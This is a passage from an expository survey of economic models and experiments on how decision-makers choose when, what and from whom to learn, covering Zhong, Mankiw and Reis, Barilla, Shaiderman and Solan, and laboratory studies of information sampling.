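Liang and colleagues give three conditions under which a decider facing more than two attributes starts with one source and adds others in stages, never dropping any. It is enough that the sources always remain substitutes, that they always remain complements, or that the attributes are not too strongly related to one another.

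The third condition eventually holds whatever the prior, as long as the decider keeps learning about every attribute. Liang and colleagues had already found something similar in 2018 for signals that arrive one period at a time. In most cases, it eventually becomes optimal to pick the source that is most informative at the moment, because the signals become almost independent from the decider's point of view.

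### Why it can pay to gamble on the decision time

So far in this section, the deciders have had to use the sources available to them. Zhong (2017), in *Time preference and information acquisition*, lets the decider design any sequence of signals, with a limit on how much they learn per unit of time. The measure of learning is posterior-separable, as in the theory of attention costs. Zhong fixes how much the decider must know before acting and asks which sequence of signals is the best way to learn it.

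In Zhong's example, the two states are equally likely and the decider must learn the state for certain. The uncertainty at belief p is 1 − 4(p − 0.5)², which is 1 at the start, and the decider can remove 1 unit of it per unit of time. A payoff at time t is worth e^(−t) times as much as the same payoff now. Zhong compares three ways to learn:

- *Accumulation*: the decider becomes steadily more certain. At time t the belief is (1 + √t)/2 or (1 − √t)/2, and it can jump from one to the other. The decider learns the state at exactly t = 1.
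- *Gaussian learning*: the belief moves up and down continuously at random until it reaches 0 or 1.
- *Poisson learning*: the decider learns nothing until proof arrives, at a rate of 1 per unit of time.

The average decision time is 1 in all three cases. A posterior-separable measure adds up over steps, so the decider has to remove 1 unit of uncertainty on average however they learn, and they remove it at a rate of 1 per unit of time. But the spread of decision times differs, and a decider who discounts the future prefers an uncertain decision time to a certain one with the same average. An equal chance of deciding at time 0 or time 2 gives an average discount factor of (1 + 0.135)/2 = 0.568, whereas deciding at time 1 for certain gives 0.368.

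In the launch example, where knowing the state is worth 50 at a prior of 0.5, the expected payoffs are:

| Way of learning | Decision time | Average discount factor | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulation | always 1 | 0.368 | 18.4 |
| Gaussian | varies | 0.459 | 23.0 |
| Poisson | varies most | 0.5 | 25 |

Zhong proves that, among all ways of learning that do not waste capacity, waiting for decisive news always gives the most spread-out decision times. Waiting for decisive news is therefore best under any form of discounting in which each further delay matters less than the one before. If every unit of delay matters equally, only the average decision time matters, and all these ways of learning are equally good.

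The ranking can also reverse. If the company must decide by time 1 and does not discount before then, accumulation guarantees that it will know the state in time. With Poisson learning, the probability that it will know is only 63%, which gives an expected value of 31.6 instead of 50.

### Why the models give different answers

Here are the main assumptions of these models and the advice that follows:

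| Model | How evidence arrives | Sources | Cost of time | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscarini and Smith | gradually | one, with a chosen intensity | discounting | do more research as the position becomes more valuable |
| Fudenberg and colleagues | gradually | two, fixed | constant | divide attention equally and accept weaker evidence later on |
| Che and Mierendorff | as rare proof | two, fixed | constant, discounting or both | look for proof against a strong belief, or in favour of a moderate one |
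| Liang and colleagues | gradually | several, fixed | almost any | start with the most informative source, then add the others |
| Zhong | as the decider chooses | designed, with a limit on speed | discounting | wait for decisive news |

The fourth model differs from the third because of the type of evidence. With normal signals, the decider knows in advance how much each source will reduce the variance, so the results so far give no reason to change the order. With rare proof, the absence of news shifts the decider's belief, and that belief determines which source is better. Che and Mierendorff suggest gradual models for learning from repeated samples, as in clinical trials, and rare-proof models for criminal investigations or the search for a scientific breakthrough.

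One difference between fixed and designed sources is how much the time needed to learn depends on the decider's belief. In Zhong's example, as with other posterior-separable measures, removing all uncertainty takes less time for someone who is nearly sure, on average 1 unit from a belief of 0.5 but only 0.36 from a belief of 0.9. With the two fixed sources in the launch example, waiting for proof takes 2 months on average from 0.5 and still takes 1.42 from 0.9.

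This also changes the predictions about mistakes. In Wald's problem and in the standard theory of rational inattention, the accuracy of each action is the same at every prior where the decider learns anything. With two fixed sources of proof, accuracy depends on the prior. Deciders with moderate beliefs take a long time but make no mistakes, while those who are already fairly confident decide quickly and are sometimes wrong.

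Discounting and a constant cost of time are interchangeable in some models but not in others. Under a constant cost, Zhong's decision-maker has no reason to prefer decisive news. The choice between own-biased and opposite-biased learning still matters, however, because the two plans differ in average waiting time and chance of a mistake. Greater impatience usually makes people learn less. In Moscarini and Smith's model, a higher interest rate makes the company stop sooner but can also make it do more research per month before then, because each month of delay costs more.

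## From 2002: how often to look when the facts keep changing

In most of the problems so far, the state is fixed, so whatever the decider has learned stays true. If the state changes, that knowledge goes out of date, and a decider who acts repeatedly must also choose how often to look again.

Suppose the company's product is on the market and the company decides each month whether to sell it. Selling earns 100 if demand is strong and loses 100 if it is weak, and not selling earns 0. The company learns about demand only by buying a report, which is always right and costs 60. As in the earlier example of obsolete reports, demand has a 10% chance of switching each month, so a report is worth 50 when fresh and loses a fifth of its value each month. A company that buys a report every n months therefore nets an average per month of

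[250 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ) − 60] / n

This is 15 if it buys a report every two months, 20.7 every three, 21.9 every four and 21.6 every five, so it should buy one every four months.

### A fixed cost for every look

Here the company chooses only how often to look, which is how economists first studied changing facts. *Sticky Information Versus Sticky Prices* (Mankiw and Reis, 2002) assumes this frequency rather than deriving it. In its model, every firm sets a new price each quarter, but only a random 25% of firms have up-to-date information. The others follow plans they made earlier. A firm updates once a year on average, and 32% of firms have not updated a year after an event.

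This is enough to make an economy respond slowly. After a sudden fall in demand, the effect on inflation is largest after seven quarters, whereas in the standard model, where firms rarely change their prices, it is largest immediately. Even a firm that has heard the news changes its price only a little, because it knows that its competitors have not heard it.

Reis (2004), in *Inattentive Consumers*, derived how often people update their plans from the cost of gathering information and planning. Between updates, a person's spending follows a path fixed in advance, whatever happens to their income. People who face less risk, or mind it less, update less often. Even a very small cost can lead to long gaps, because acting on slightly old information is almost as good as acting on fresh information. Likewise, if demand in the company's problem has only a 1% chance of switching each month, the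 company should buy a report every 12 months at a price of 60 and every 6 months at a price of 15. When demand changes slowly, the best interval grows roughly with the square root of the price.

Reis also considers people who plan how much to save and spend whatever is left. Some of them should never update. If their income shocks are independent over time, they know next month's savings in advance, so they face the same problem next month as now. If updating is not worthwhile today, it never will be. Reis estimates that about a third of Americans behave like this.

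Reis (2006), in *Inattentive Producers*, found that firms with such costs also choose to update only now and then. Alvarez, Lippi and Paciello (2015), in *Monetary Shocks in Models with Inattentive Producers*, point out that changes in monetary policy have large effects on output only if the intervals between observations are long or vary a lot. Earlier models had either long, constant intervals or short, variable ones.

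### Choosing what to learn as well as when

In these models, a look reveals everything. Barilla lets the decider choose both when to update and what to learn each time. The state has two values and jumps from one to the other at random. Let π be the long-run share of time that it spends in the first state, and λ the total rate of switching, which measures volatility. Without new information, belief in the first state drifts from p towards π:

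p after time t = π + (p − π) × e^(−λt)

The decider acts at every moment without observing the payoffs, and discounts future payoffs at a rate r. Each update has a fixed cost F plus a posterior-separable cost equal to the expected increase in G, a measure of certainty. If the state never changed, the decider would update at most once, so any repeated learning happens because the state changes.

Let W(p) be the expected payoff of the best plan at belief p. Then

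W(p) = max over waiting times τ of { payoff earned while waiting + e^(−rτ) × [R(belief after τ) − F] }

where R is the average of W over the posteriors of the best signal, minus that signal's variable cost. This splits the problem in two. Choosing the signal is a one-off learning problem, with W in place of the payoff from acting once. Choosing τ is a stopping problem, and an easy one because belief moves along a known path until the next update.

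W appears on both sides of the equation, as it did in Wald's problem. Barilla proves that it has only one solution. One can approach that solution by starting with the payoff of a decider who never learns, then allowing one update, then two, and so on.

The string method from the theory of attention costs stretches a string over the graph of W(p) − G(p). The gap between the string and the graph at any belief is the gain from updating there, before subtracting the fixed cost F. The decider should wait until the gap reaches F, then choose a signal whose two posteriors are the nearest beliefs on either side at which the string touches the graph.

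### Why updates settle into a cycle

Suppose the two posteriors are on opposite sides of π. Whichever one the decider reaches, belief then drifts inwards and stays between the same two points of the string, so the next update must lead to the same two posteriors. Barilla proves that the decider always ends up either in such a cycle or not learning at all, in which case belief approaches π. In the cycle, the decider waits a fixed time after each result. This rules out, for example, frequent small checks to see whether a larger one is worthwhile.

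Barilla's main example is an investor who can hold two risky assets. Asset A has an average return of 4 in the first state and 1 in the second, and asset B has the reverse. The states are equally common in the long run. With Barilla's numbers, each update moves the investor's belief in the first state to either 0.947 or 0.053. The investor updates again when the belief has drifted to 0.817 or 0.183, which takes 0.69 units of time. At 0.817, the next update returns the belief to 0.947 with probability 0.85 and otherwise moves it to 0.053.

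Barilla describes an investor who moves gradually towards a more balanced portfolio as belief drifts, then shifts sharply after an update. The numbers in the example do not produce the gradual move. By Barilla's formula, the best share of A is 0.5 + 1.5 × (2p − 1), capped at 1, so the investor holds only A whenever the belief p is above 2/3. On the same cycle, p falls only from 94.7% to 81.7% between updates, so the portfolio stays entirely in A. If the investor were three times as risk-averse, the best share of A would equal p and fall with it.

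In another version, one state brings ordinary returns and the other a "gold rush" with higher returns and more risk. The investor waits 1.05 units of time after news that points to ordinary returns, but only 0.47 after news that points to a gold rush. This resembles the *ostrich effect*, the finding that investors check their portfolios less often after poor performance. Barilla stresses that the example shows only that such behaviour can be rational.

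### Too uncertain to start

Two people with the same costs and payoffs can behave differently forever if they start with different beliefs. Suppose the gap between string and graph is smaller than F at π but reaches F at beliefs on both sides of it. Then someone who starts with a fairly firm belief updates before it drifts too far and stays in the cycle, while someone who starts near π never learns anything.

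Barilla calls this a *learning trap*. Liang and Mu's researchers fell into one because each looked only one step ahead. Barilla's agents plan perfectly but can still be trapped, because becoming certain costs more than staying certain. In the portfolio example, the variable cost of the signal is 58% higher for an investor starting at 0.5 than for one who updates at 0.817.

A broker's fee can make a trap more likely. Suppose investing in the risky assets costs 2.5 per unit of time. At even odds, the best mix of A and B is worth only 2.25, so an uninformed investor holds the safe asset. If the fee or the cost of information is high enough, that investor will never find it worth starting to learn, while someone who began with better information keeps investing and updating. Barilla adds that this matters for welfare if other people benefit from what investors learn, or if unequal access to information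 is a concern in itself.

### Why volatility can make people look less

Faster change gives the decider more to find out, but it also makes each update go out of date sooner. The company that pays 60 for a perfect report shows how the two effects compete:

| Chance that demand switches each month | Best interval between reports | Net payoff per month |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12 months | 39.9 |
| 10% | 4 months | 21.9 |
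| 20% | 3 months | 12.7 |
| 40% | 3 months | 0.7 |
| 41% | 4 months | 0.2 |
| 42% | never | 0 |

A report that the company uses forever is worth 250 in total if the chance of switching is 10%, but only 59.5, less than its price, if the chance is 42%. Just below 42%, the company should use each report for longer, because a report is worth barely more than its price and the company has to collect nearly all of that value to make a profit.

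Barilla proves a similar pattern for all problems that treat the two states symmetrically. When the state hardly ever changes, the decider almost never updates, and more volatility shortens the interval between updates. Above some level of volatility, the decider never updates, and just below that level, more volatility lengthens the interval. Between these extremes, the frequency of updates can change in almost any way as volatility rises, and in some examples it goes up and down several times. An observer therefore can't infer from rare updates that someone faces a stable world.

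### Confirming until rare news arrives

As the fixed cost F shrinks to zero, the gap that triggers an update shrinks too, so the decider updates sooner after each result. In the limit, the decider's belief stays constant until a rare piece of news moves it to another level. At every moment they look for a sign that the state has changed, and finding none makes them slightly more confident, which exactly offsets the drift.

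The two beliefs can be calculated directly. Let u(p) be the payoff per unit of time from the best action at belief p, and G′ the slope of G. Barilla defines

f(p) = u(p) − r × G(p) + λ × (π − p) × G′(p)

The last term is the cost of the information needed to keep the belief at p, since the decider becomes less certain as the facts change. A string stretched over the graph of f touches it at one point on each side of π, and in the long run the decider holds one of these two beliefs. If the string touches the graph at π itself, the decider does best not to learn.

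For the company with monthly sales, a 10% chance of switching corresponds to λ = 0.223. Suppose information costs 50 per nat with no fixed cost, and the company hardly discounts the future. The string then touches at 0.072 and 0.928. When the company believes that demand is strong with probability 0.928, it sells and earns 85.6 per month on average, and when that probability is 0.072, it sells nothing. It holds each belief half the time, so it earns 42.8 per month on average and pays 12.2 for information, which leaves 30.6.

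Without any news, the company's belief would start to fall from 0.928 by 0.0955 per month. News that demand has probably weakened would lower it by 0.856. For the two to balance, the news must arrive 0.0955 / 0.856 = 0.11 times per month, or once every nine months on average, as often as demand switches. If demand switched twice as fast, the company would accept less certain beliefs, 0.15 and 0.85, and change its mind twice as often.

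Waiting for decisive news is best in Zhong's model because the decider is impatient, and in Barilla's because information decays and costs no more when acquired in tiny amounts.

Someone who holds only two beliefs takes only two actions, even if the best action, such as what price to set, varies smoothly with belief. Economists often explain why firms change prices in occasional jumps by assuming that each change is costly. Barilla's result is an alternative explanation, and how to tell the two apart in data is an open question.

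Most of these results depend on the posterior-separable cost, and the simple cycle also depends on having only two states. With three or more, the path of beliefs can curve, and the decider may move between several sets of posteriors instead of repeating one. If free news also arrives between updates, the updates come at random times and the decider can leave the cycle.

### One question a day before a fixed date

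Shaiderman and Solan (2026), in *Value of Information in Dynamic Decision Making*, ask instead how early someone should start looking at a state that keeps changing if the decision has a fixed date. Their example is a naval unit that must say where a submarine is on a given day. The submarine moves between k sectors according to a Markov chain. Each day the unit checks one sector, for free, and learns only whether the submarine is there. On day n, after n − 1 checks, the unit makes its prediction and gets a payoff between 0 and 1.

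Suppose first that the chain starts from its *stationary distribution*, meaning that the probability of each sector is the same every day until the unit learns something. Starting a day earlier then never hurts, because the unit can ignore the first check and face exactly the shorter problem. Write v(n) for the best expected payoff and v(∞) for its limit. Shaiderman and Solan prove that

v(∞) − v(n) ≤ (1 − 1/k)^(n − 1)

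To see why, suppose the unit checks a random sector each day. Wherever the submarine is, each check has a 1/k chance of finding it, so the right-hand side is the probability that n − 1 checks all fail. A successful check reveals the submarine's exact position that day. Shaiderman and Solan show that a unit which learns the position at some point before the prediction does at least as well, on average, as v(∞). The unit can therefore do worse than v(∞) only if every check fails, and then by at most 1.

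With four sectors, the bound guarantees that 17 checks leave less than 0.01 to gain. The actual remaining gain is often much smaller. In one example, the submarine stays where it is with probability 0.36 each day and otherwise picks again from all four sectors, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The payoff is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise.

| Number of checks | Probability of a correct prediction |
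|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.4888 |
| 2 | 0.5001 |
| 3 | 0.5001 |

If the unit has only one check, it should use it on the third sector, even though the fourth is the most likely. If it finds the submarine in the third sector, predicting that sector will be right with probability 0.552. If it doesn't, the chance that predicting the fourth is right rises to 0.462. Checking the fourth sector instead would give an overall chance of a correct prediction of only 0.4696.

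The third check adds nothing, and Shaiderman and Solan prove that once an extra day adds nothing, no further day will. This rule depends on starting from the stationary distribution. In the launch decision, by contrast, the third balanced test had value at even odds even though the second had none.

In other chains, every extra check improves the prediction. Suppose four sectors form a circle and the submarine moves to one of the two neighbouring sectors each day. Finding it once reveals which pair of sectors it could be in on the final day, so the prediction is right half the time. Until the unit finds it, the prediction is right less often. The probability of a correct prediction is 0.25 with no checks, 0.375 with one and 0.4375 with two, and it approaches 0.5 without reaching it.

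From other starting points, a longer horizon can lower the payoff at every step. Suppose there are two harbours. A submarine in the north harbour stays there with probability 2/3, and one in the south harbour moves north with probability 1/2. It starts in the north with probability 2/3. A unit that must predict at once says "north" and is right with probability 0.667. If it must predict tomorrow instead, it can check today, which reveals the submarine's position because there are only two harbours. The prediction will be right with probability 2/3 if the submarine is in the north today and 1/2 if it is in the south, so the average is

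2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 0.611

With two checks it is 0.602, and in general

v(n) = 0.6 + (1/15) × (1/6)^(n − 1)

Shaiderman and Solan describe this as information having a negative value at every step, but the checks are worth exactly zero, because "north" is at least as good a prediction as "south" whatever they show. The payoff falls because each extra day also moves the prediction further from the initial sighting, which becomes less useful as the probability that the submarine is in the north approaches its long-run value of 0.6. By Good's theorem, a free check can never lower the payoff for a given prediction date.

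A unit with a fresh sighting should therefore choose an early date for its prediction if it can. The advantage is short-lived. Shaiderman and Solan prove that the payoffs from all starting points converge geometrically to the same limit for any chain that can eventually reach every state from every other and does not move in a fixed cycle.

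## 2010 to 2026: experiments on the information people choose

The models so far show which information a decider should buy. Experimenters have given people the same kinds of problem, usually for money, and compared their choices with the best plan. Dean and Neligh ran such experiments on attention. Other researchers have studied how many observations people take, which questions they ask and which sources they consult.

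### How many observations people buy

Descamps, Massoni and Page (2019), in *Learning to hesitate*, gave 162 students at an Australian university Wald's problem. A computer picked one of two urns at random. One contained six white balls and four black ones, and the other contained four white and six black. The computer drew balls one at a time, putting each back, until the student stopped it and guessed which urn it was. A correct guess earned 20 Australian dollars and a wrong one earned nothing. Each student played 80 rounds at a price of $0.10, $0.50 or $1 per ball, and one round, chosen at random, determined their payment.

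As with the balanced test, the best rule for someone who maximises expected money is to stop when one colour leads by a certain number.

| Price per ball | Best lead | Average lead when students stopped | Average balls under the best rule | Average balls students bought | Payoff lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 5 | 2.9 | 19.1 | 9.4 | 13% |
| $0.50 | 2 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 6.6 | 11% |
| $1 | 1 | 1.7 | 1 | 4.2 | 24% |

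The students bought fewer balls at higher prices, as the theory predicts, but they reacted too weakly to price, buying too few balls when they were cheap and too many when they were expensive. 6.8% of decisions came at exactly the best moment, and 23.5% came within one ball of it. By Wald's formulas, a lead of six is slightly better than five at the lowest price, so students facing that price were even further from the best rule than the table suggests.

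Attitudes to risk do not explain the pattern. Students who were risk-neutral on a separate test did no better than the others. Presenting the $20 as something to keep instead of something to win made no significant difference either. If students had felt the price of each ball as a loss, they would have bought fewer balls, so this would make the excess purchases at $0.50 and $1 harder to explain.

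In the version published in 2021, Descamps and colleagues attribute the pattern to random errors in comparing the value of stopping with the value of continuing. At $1 the best plan is to stop after the first ball, so an error can only lead to buying more. At $0.10 the best plan is to buy many balls, which gives students many chances to stop too soon. With practice, students got closer to the best plan at the two higher prices, but they still bought too many balls in the last 20 rounds. They did not improve at $0.10.

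The benchmark leaves out the students' time, and each ball took two seconds. At $0.10 a ball, the students stopped at a lead of about three, which would be the best rule if a ball cost between $0.24 and $0.37. Because only one round in 80 counted, a student who valued their time at about $3 to $6 an hour would face such a cost. Buying too few cheap balls may therefore have been reasonable, but including the students' time makes buying too many expensive ones look even worse.

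In *Information sampling behavior with explicit sampling costs* (Juni, Gureckis and Maloney, 2016), participants tried to touch an invisible circular target on a screen. They could buy dots scattered around its centre, and each dot raised their chance of a hit but reduced the prize. Suppose the target's radius equals the standard deviation of the dots in each direction, and a person touches exactly the average position of n dots. The chance of a hit is then 1 − e^(−n/2). If the prize starts at 100 and falls by 10 for each dot, the expected prize is highest with three dots, at 70 × 0.777 = 54.4, compared with 50.6 for two and 51.9 for four.

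Juni and colleagues ran two conditions with different prizes and prices. Participants bought too many dots in one and about the right number in the other. When deciding how many to buy, the participants also took into account how scattered the dots on the screen happened to be. Someone who knows how widely dots scatter in general should ignore this, because only the number of dots affects the chance of a hit. Juni and colleagues suggest that participants may not have fully learned the general scatter.

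Other tasks give similarly mixed results. *Active information sampling in health and disease*, a 2025 review, describes early work in which people watched too many flashes of a light before making a prediction, and other studies in which they drew too few cards before deciding which deck was more profitable. But if cards are free, the right number to draw depends on how much a person's time is worth, so an experimenter who says people drew too few is assuming a value for their time.

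In some experiments, people have limited time and each piece of information uses some of it. Suppose a player has one minute to answer questions, gaining 1 point for a right answer and losing 1 for a wrong one. Each question takes one second to open and one second per clue, and a clue is right 70% of the time. Taking one clue per question allows 30 answers and gives an expected score of 12. Taking three raises accuracy to 78% but allows only 15 answers, for an expected score of about 8.5. In tasks with this kind of trade-off, people tend to spend too long on each question, although they adapt when the experimenter explicitly changes the conditions.

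### Which questions people ask

Lindley's information gain and Howard's value for the decision can favour different questions. In *Experience matters* (2010), Nelson, McKenzie and colleagues tested which measure people follow. They had 129 students at the University of California, San Diego, classify pictures of plankton into two species using two features, such as eye colour and claw colour.

In one version, 70% of the specimens belonged to species A. One feature had a rare form that appeared in 24% of species B and never in species A. The other had a form that appeared in 57% of species A and never in species B. These features resemble weaker versions of the failure-revealing and success-revealing tests, respectively, at a prior of 0.7.

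A student who looks at no features and always guesses A is right 70% of the time. Looking at the first feature raises this to 77.2%. Looking at the second identifies 40% of specimens as certainly A, but leaves the two species almost equally likely for the rest. A is still the best guess for every specimen, so looking at the second feature doesn't make the student right more often. Yet its information gain is 0.280 bits, compared with 0.135 for the first.

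The students first learned these frequencies by classifying specimens with both features visible and finding out after each guess whether they were right. The median student in this version needed 933 attempts to master the task. The students then classified 101 more specimens, uncovering only one feature of each. For 97% of these specimens, the median student uncovered the feature that improved their guesses.

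The experiment had four versions, each designed so that the question giving the best chance of a correct answer was not the best by another measure of usefulness. After the plankton task, the same students rated questions about imaginary aliens, with the same probabilities given in words and numbers. Another 85 students did only a task like the second one.

| Version | Measures favouring the less useful feature | Chose the more useful feature after learning by experience | Chose it after being told the numbers |
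|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | information gain, average change in belief, chance of certainty | 82% | 27% |
| 2 | the same three | 82% | 30% |
| 3 | average change in belief | 96% | 65% |
| 4 | chance of certainty | 97% | 58% |

People who had learned from experience chose questions by their value to the decision. When both features raised the chance of a correct answer equally, only 12 of 22 students chose the one with the larger information gain. The main exception was a version in which only the less useful feature could give certainty, and 6 of 20 students preferred it.

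Choices in the verbal task were much closer to chance and tended to favour information gain. A student's choice in one task did not predict their choice in the other. Experiments that only tell people the probabilities may therefore be a poor guide to how they search in familiar surroundings.

In the plankton task, every correct answer counted the same, so the chance of a correct answer was the right measure of value. That measure doesn't work when mistakes have different costs, such as 300 for a failed launch and 100 for a missed success.

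Meder and Nelson (2012), in *Information search with situation-specific reward functions*, tested cases in which the feature that most improves accuracy is not the one that earns the most. Participants who had learned with feedback about the true category later looked at the feature that most improved accuracy, even when another would have earned them more. Participants who had learned with unequal rewards looked at the feature that earned the most, as long as the rewards stayed the same. When the experimenters then rewarded only accuracy, these participants mostly kept looking at the feature that had been best under the old rewards, although another was now better. When participants learned the probabilities from words and numbers, neither accuracy nor reward consistently predicted their choices.

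People seem to learn which question is useful in a situation without learning to recalculate its value when the payoffs change. Meder and Nelson contrast this with rapid pointing at a target beside a penalty zone. People who have practised the movement shift their aim as soon as they learn the penalties, and typically earn over 95% of the maximum.

Rischall, Hunter and colleagues (2023), in *Inefficient prioritization of task-relevant attributes during instrumental information demand*, gave 610 people online a problem that they could solve without practice. In a typical round, one lottery paid 285 or 315 points and another paid 140 or 260, with the two amounts in each lottery equally likely. The player would receive both prizes but could uncover only one. The best way to predict the total is to uncover the second lottery's prize, because it is less certain; the size of the prizes is irrelevant.

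In one task, players guessed whether the total was above 500, and a correct guess earned them the total. Players who uncovered the second prize always knew the answer and could expect 500 points, while those who uncovered the first could expect only 280, even with the best guess. In another task, players could exchange a low prize they had uncovered for that lottery's average. This exchange could gain them four times as many points in the second lottery as in the first.

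Even so, the largest group of players tended to uncover the lottery with the higher average prize, and chose the less certain one only about 50% to 80% of the time. They did only modestly better than in a task where the information had no use. Another group chose the less certain lottery more than 90% of the time. Players got no feedback on their guesses and earned only $1 per 2,000 points. Stronger incentives or feedback might have helped, as feedback did in the plankton task, but the best strategy did not require calculating probabilities.

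### Which sources people consult

In *How Do People Choose Between Biased Information Sources*, Charness, Oprea and Yuksel (2018) had 344 people guess whether a ball from an urn was green or orange. Participants could see the mix of colours, and the more likely colour had a probability of 0.7, 0.75 or 0.8. Before guessing, they chose one of two computerised advisers with opposite biases. A correct guess in a randomly chosen round earned $10.

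In half of the main problems, the advisers could make false reports. In a problem where green was more likely, one adviser always said "green" for a green ball and said "orange" for 70% of orange balls, so a report of "orange" proved that the ball was orange, as with the failure-revealing test. The other adviser always said "orange" for an orange ball and said "green" for 70% of green balls. The first adviser, which was biased towards the participant's prior, was the better choice.

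In the other half, the advisers never lied but could stay silent. One revealed 70% of orange balls and 30% of green ones, and the other did the reverse. For someone who thought green was more likely, the better adviser was the one that revealed more orange balls. It counts as biased against the prior because it reports "orange" more often and "green" less often than the other.

In both kinds of problem, the better adviser is the one more likely to reveal the unlikely colour. At a prior of 0.7, a participant who chooses this adviser can guess correctly 91% of the time, compared with 79% with the other adviser. Participants chose the better adviser 64% of the time when advisers could make false reports and 52% of the time when they could stay silent. They understood the instructions, since they chose correctly 89% of the time in control problems where one adviser Blackwell dominated the other.

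Most participants followed a consistent rule. About 70% fitted one of four rules with at most two exceptions in 12 choices, compared with 8% of simulated participants who chose at random. Among those who fitted:

- 35% chose the better adviser.
- 35% chose the adviser biased towards their prior.
- 17% chose the adviser biased against their prior.
- 13% chose the adviser most likely to give conclusive proof.

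People who chose the better adviser achieved 91% of the possible improvement in their guesses. Those who sought confirmation or contradiction achieved between 43% and 48%, and those who sought certainty achieved 19%.

The usual explanations for seeking confirmation, that people enjoy hearing they are right or distrust sources that disagree with them, do not fit well here. The participants had no reason to care about the colour of a ball, their prior changed from round to round, and they knew exactly how reliable each adviser was.

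Charness and colleagues also tested whether people avoid the better adviser because they would misuse its reports. In half of the sessions, participants later had to guess with every adviser. From these guesses, the researchers calculated that using the better adviser throughout would have raised the confirmation-seekers' share of the possible improvement from 41% to 77%. Mistaken beliefs about what the advisers' reports meant did almost nothing to explain the choices either.

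The remaining explanation is that participants used a rule of thumb that matches the adviser's bias to the prior. Many gave reasons for such rules and thought them good strategies. Participants who did badly on reasoning tests used poor rules more often. Charness and colleagues' 2021 journal version also reports strong evidence of confirmation-seeking. The participants wanted to guess correctly and would have done so more often with the other adviser, so the result shows that the theory describes their choices badly, but not that its advice is wrong.

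Montanari and Nunnari (2023) found another rule of thumb. When advisers differ in reliability, people tend to consult the more reliable one, even when their prior strongly favours one state and the other adviser would be more informative. In the launch example at a prior of 0.8, a success-revealing test that detects 80% of good products is worth 4, while a failure-revealing test that detects 60% of bad ones is worth 12. Montanari and Nunnari think people choose the more reliable adviser partly because they neglect the prior.

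People do better when they can divide their time between sources. Cassey, Evens and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Sampling of Information in Perceptual Decision-Making*, showed participants two patterns of moving dots and asked them to compare the directions of motion. Each pattern moved only while the participant looked at it, and the total time was fixed. If the noise in the patterns has standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and the participant spends times t₁ and t₂ on them, the variance of the estimated difference is

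σ₁² / t₁ + σ₂² / t₂

The variance is smallest when t₁/t₂ = σ₁/σ₂. If the first pattern is three times as noisy as the second, it should get three quarters of the time, which makes the variance 20% lower than with an equal split. Participants did spend more time on the noisier pattern, and the amount depended on how uncertain they were about each pattern's direction. Cassey and colleagues also found several departures from the best allocation, which they attribute to factors other than the quality of the sources.

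*Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling* (Callaway, Rangel and Griffiths, 2021) extended the comparison to choices between snacks. In its model, a person gets a noisy signal of how much they would enjoy a snack only while looking at it, and each signal and each switch between snacks takes a little mental effort. The best policy is to look at snacks whose value is uncertain and close to that of the current favourite. If someone estimates the values of three snacks at 8, 7 and 4, with equal uncertainty, looking more at the third is least likely to change their choice.

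Callaway and colleagues compared the policy with eye movements from two earlier experiments, one with two options and the other with three. The policy reproduced many of the known patterns, including the effects of a snack's value and of how long the person had already looked at it. Nobody can observe the cost of a glance, so they estimated the model's costs from the human data and allowed some randomness in the policy. The results are therefore weaker evidence of good choices than a comparison with known prices would be, but they show that eye movements are consistent with efficient sampling at some plausible cost.

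*Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value* found that the evidence people gathered by looking depended on their task. This counts against the idea that the eyes are simply drawn to valuable things.

Tests of how people switch between sources over time are harder to run. In *Interpretable abstractions of artificial neural networks predict behavior and neural activity* (2026), 20 participants in a brain scanner had to decide which of two patches of 100 dots contained more red dots, with the colours hidden under covers. When a participant moved the cursor to a patch, the computer waited two seconds, uncovered between 5 and 30 dots at once and then uncovered the rest one by one. Participants adjusted their sampling to the difficulty and uncertainty of the problem.

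The patches in this task differed in how much they showed at first, not in which answer they could prove. The task therefore doesn't test Che and Mierendorff's prediction that people with moderate beliefs look for proof that they are right, while those with firmer beliefs look for proof that they are wrong. The problems in Charness and colleagues' experiment don't test it either, because participants could consult only one adviser, once.

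### Paying for news that changes nothing

In all these experiments, at least some of the information could help people earn more. In the theory, information that cannot change a decision is worth nothing, so nobody should pay for it. *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Bennett, Bode and colleagues, 2016) tested this prediction in two experiments with 80 participants.

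In each round, participants had an even chance of winning 20 cents. While waiting about 18 seconds for the result, they watched a computer turn over five red or black cards. They could choose cards that predicted the result or cards that meant nothing. The informative cards were free or cost 1, 3 or 5 cents, payable only after a win. Participants knew that their choice could not affect the result.

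In the first experiment, participants chose the informative cards in 44% of rounds and gave up 2.9% of their possible winnings to see them. They nearly always preferred these cards when the cards were free and chose them less often as the price rose, but some still paid 5 cents. Their preference did not fade over seven blocks of rounds, so it probably did not come only from novelty or from a misunderstanding that experience would correct.

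Bennett and colleagues compared two models of these choices. In one, people cared only about money. In the other, they also suffered a penalty for each moment of uncertainty, which varied in size from person to person. The model with the penalty fitted better for 37 of the first 40 participants. It also fits the second experiment, in which participants chose informative cards slightly more often when the cards turned over faster.

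The comparison rules out a pure interest in money, but it does not identify the motive. Three explanations are common:

- *Curiosity*, or a dislike of uncertainty, makes knowing valuable in itself.
- *Anticipation* makes people want early news of good outcomes, which they can look forward to, and avoid early news of bad ones.
- *Habit* leads people to seek information because it usually helps them in everyday life. Bennett and colleagues suggest that a taste for information may be useful for this reason.

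Bennett and colleagues note that people prefer to learn early whether they will get an unavoidable electric shock. A dislike of uncertainty explains this preference, but not why people sometimes refuse information. Charness and colleagues cite field studies by Oster and colleagues (2013) and Sicherman and colleagues (2015) in which people gave up useful medical or financial information to stay optimistic. Anticipation explains these refusals better, so at least two motives seem to affect which information people choose.

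Rischall and colleagues also used their lotteries to test the usual version of anticipation, in which people look forward to their total winnings. Such a player has no reason to uncover the lottery with the larger prizes, because seeing a large prize there does not mean that the total will be larger. Players uncovered it anyway. Rischall and colleagues suggest that people enjoy the sight of a large prize for its own sake, but a habit of looking at whatever is most valuable would produce the same choices in this experiment.

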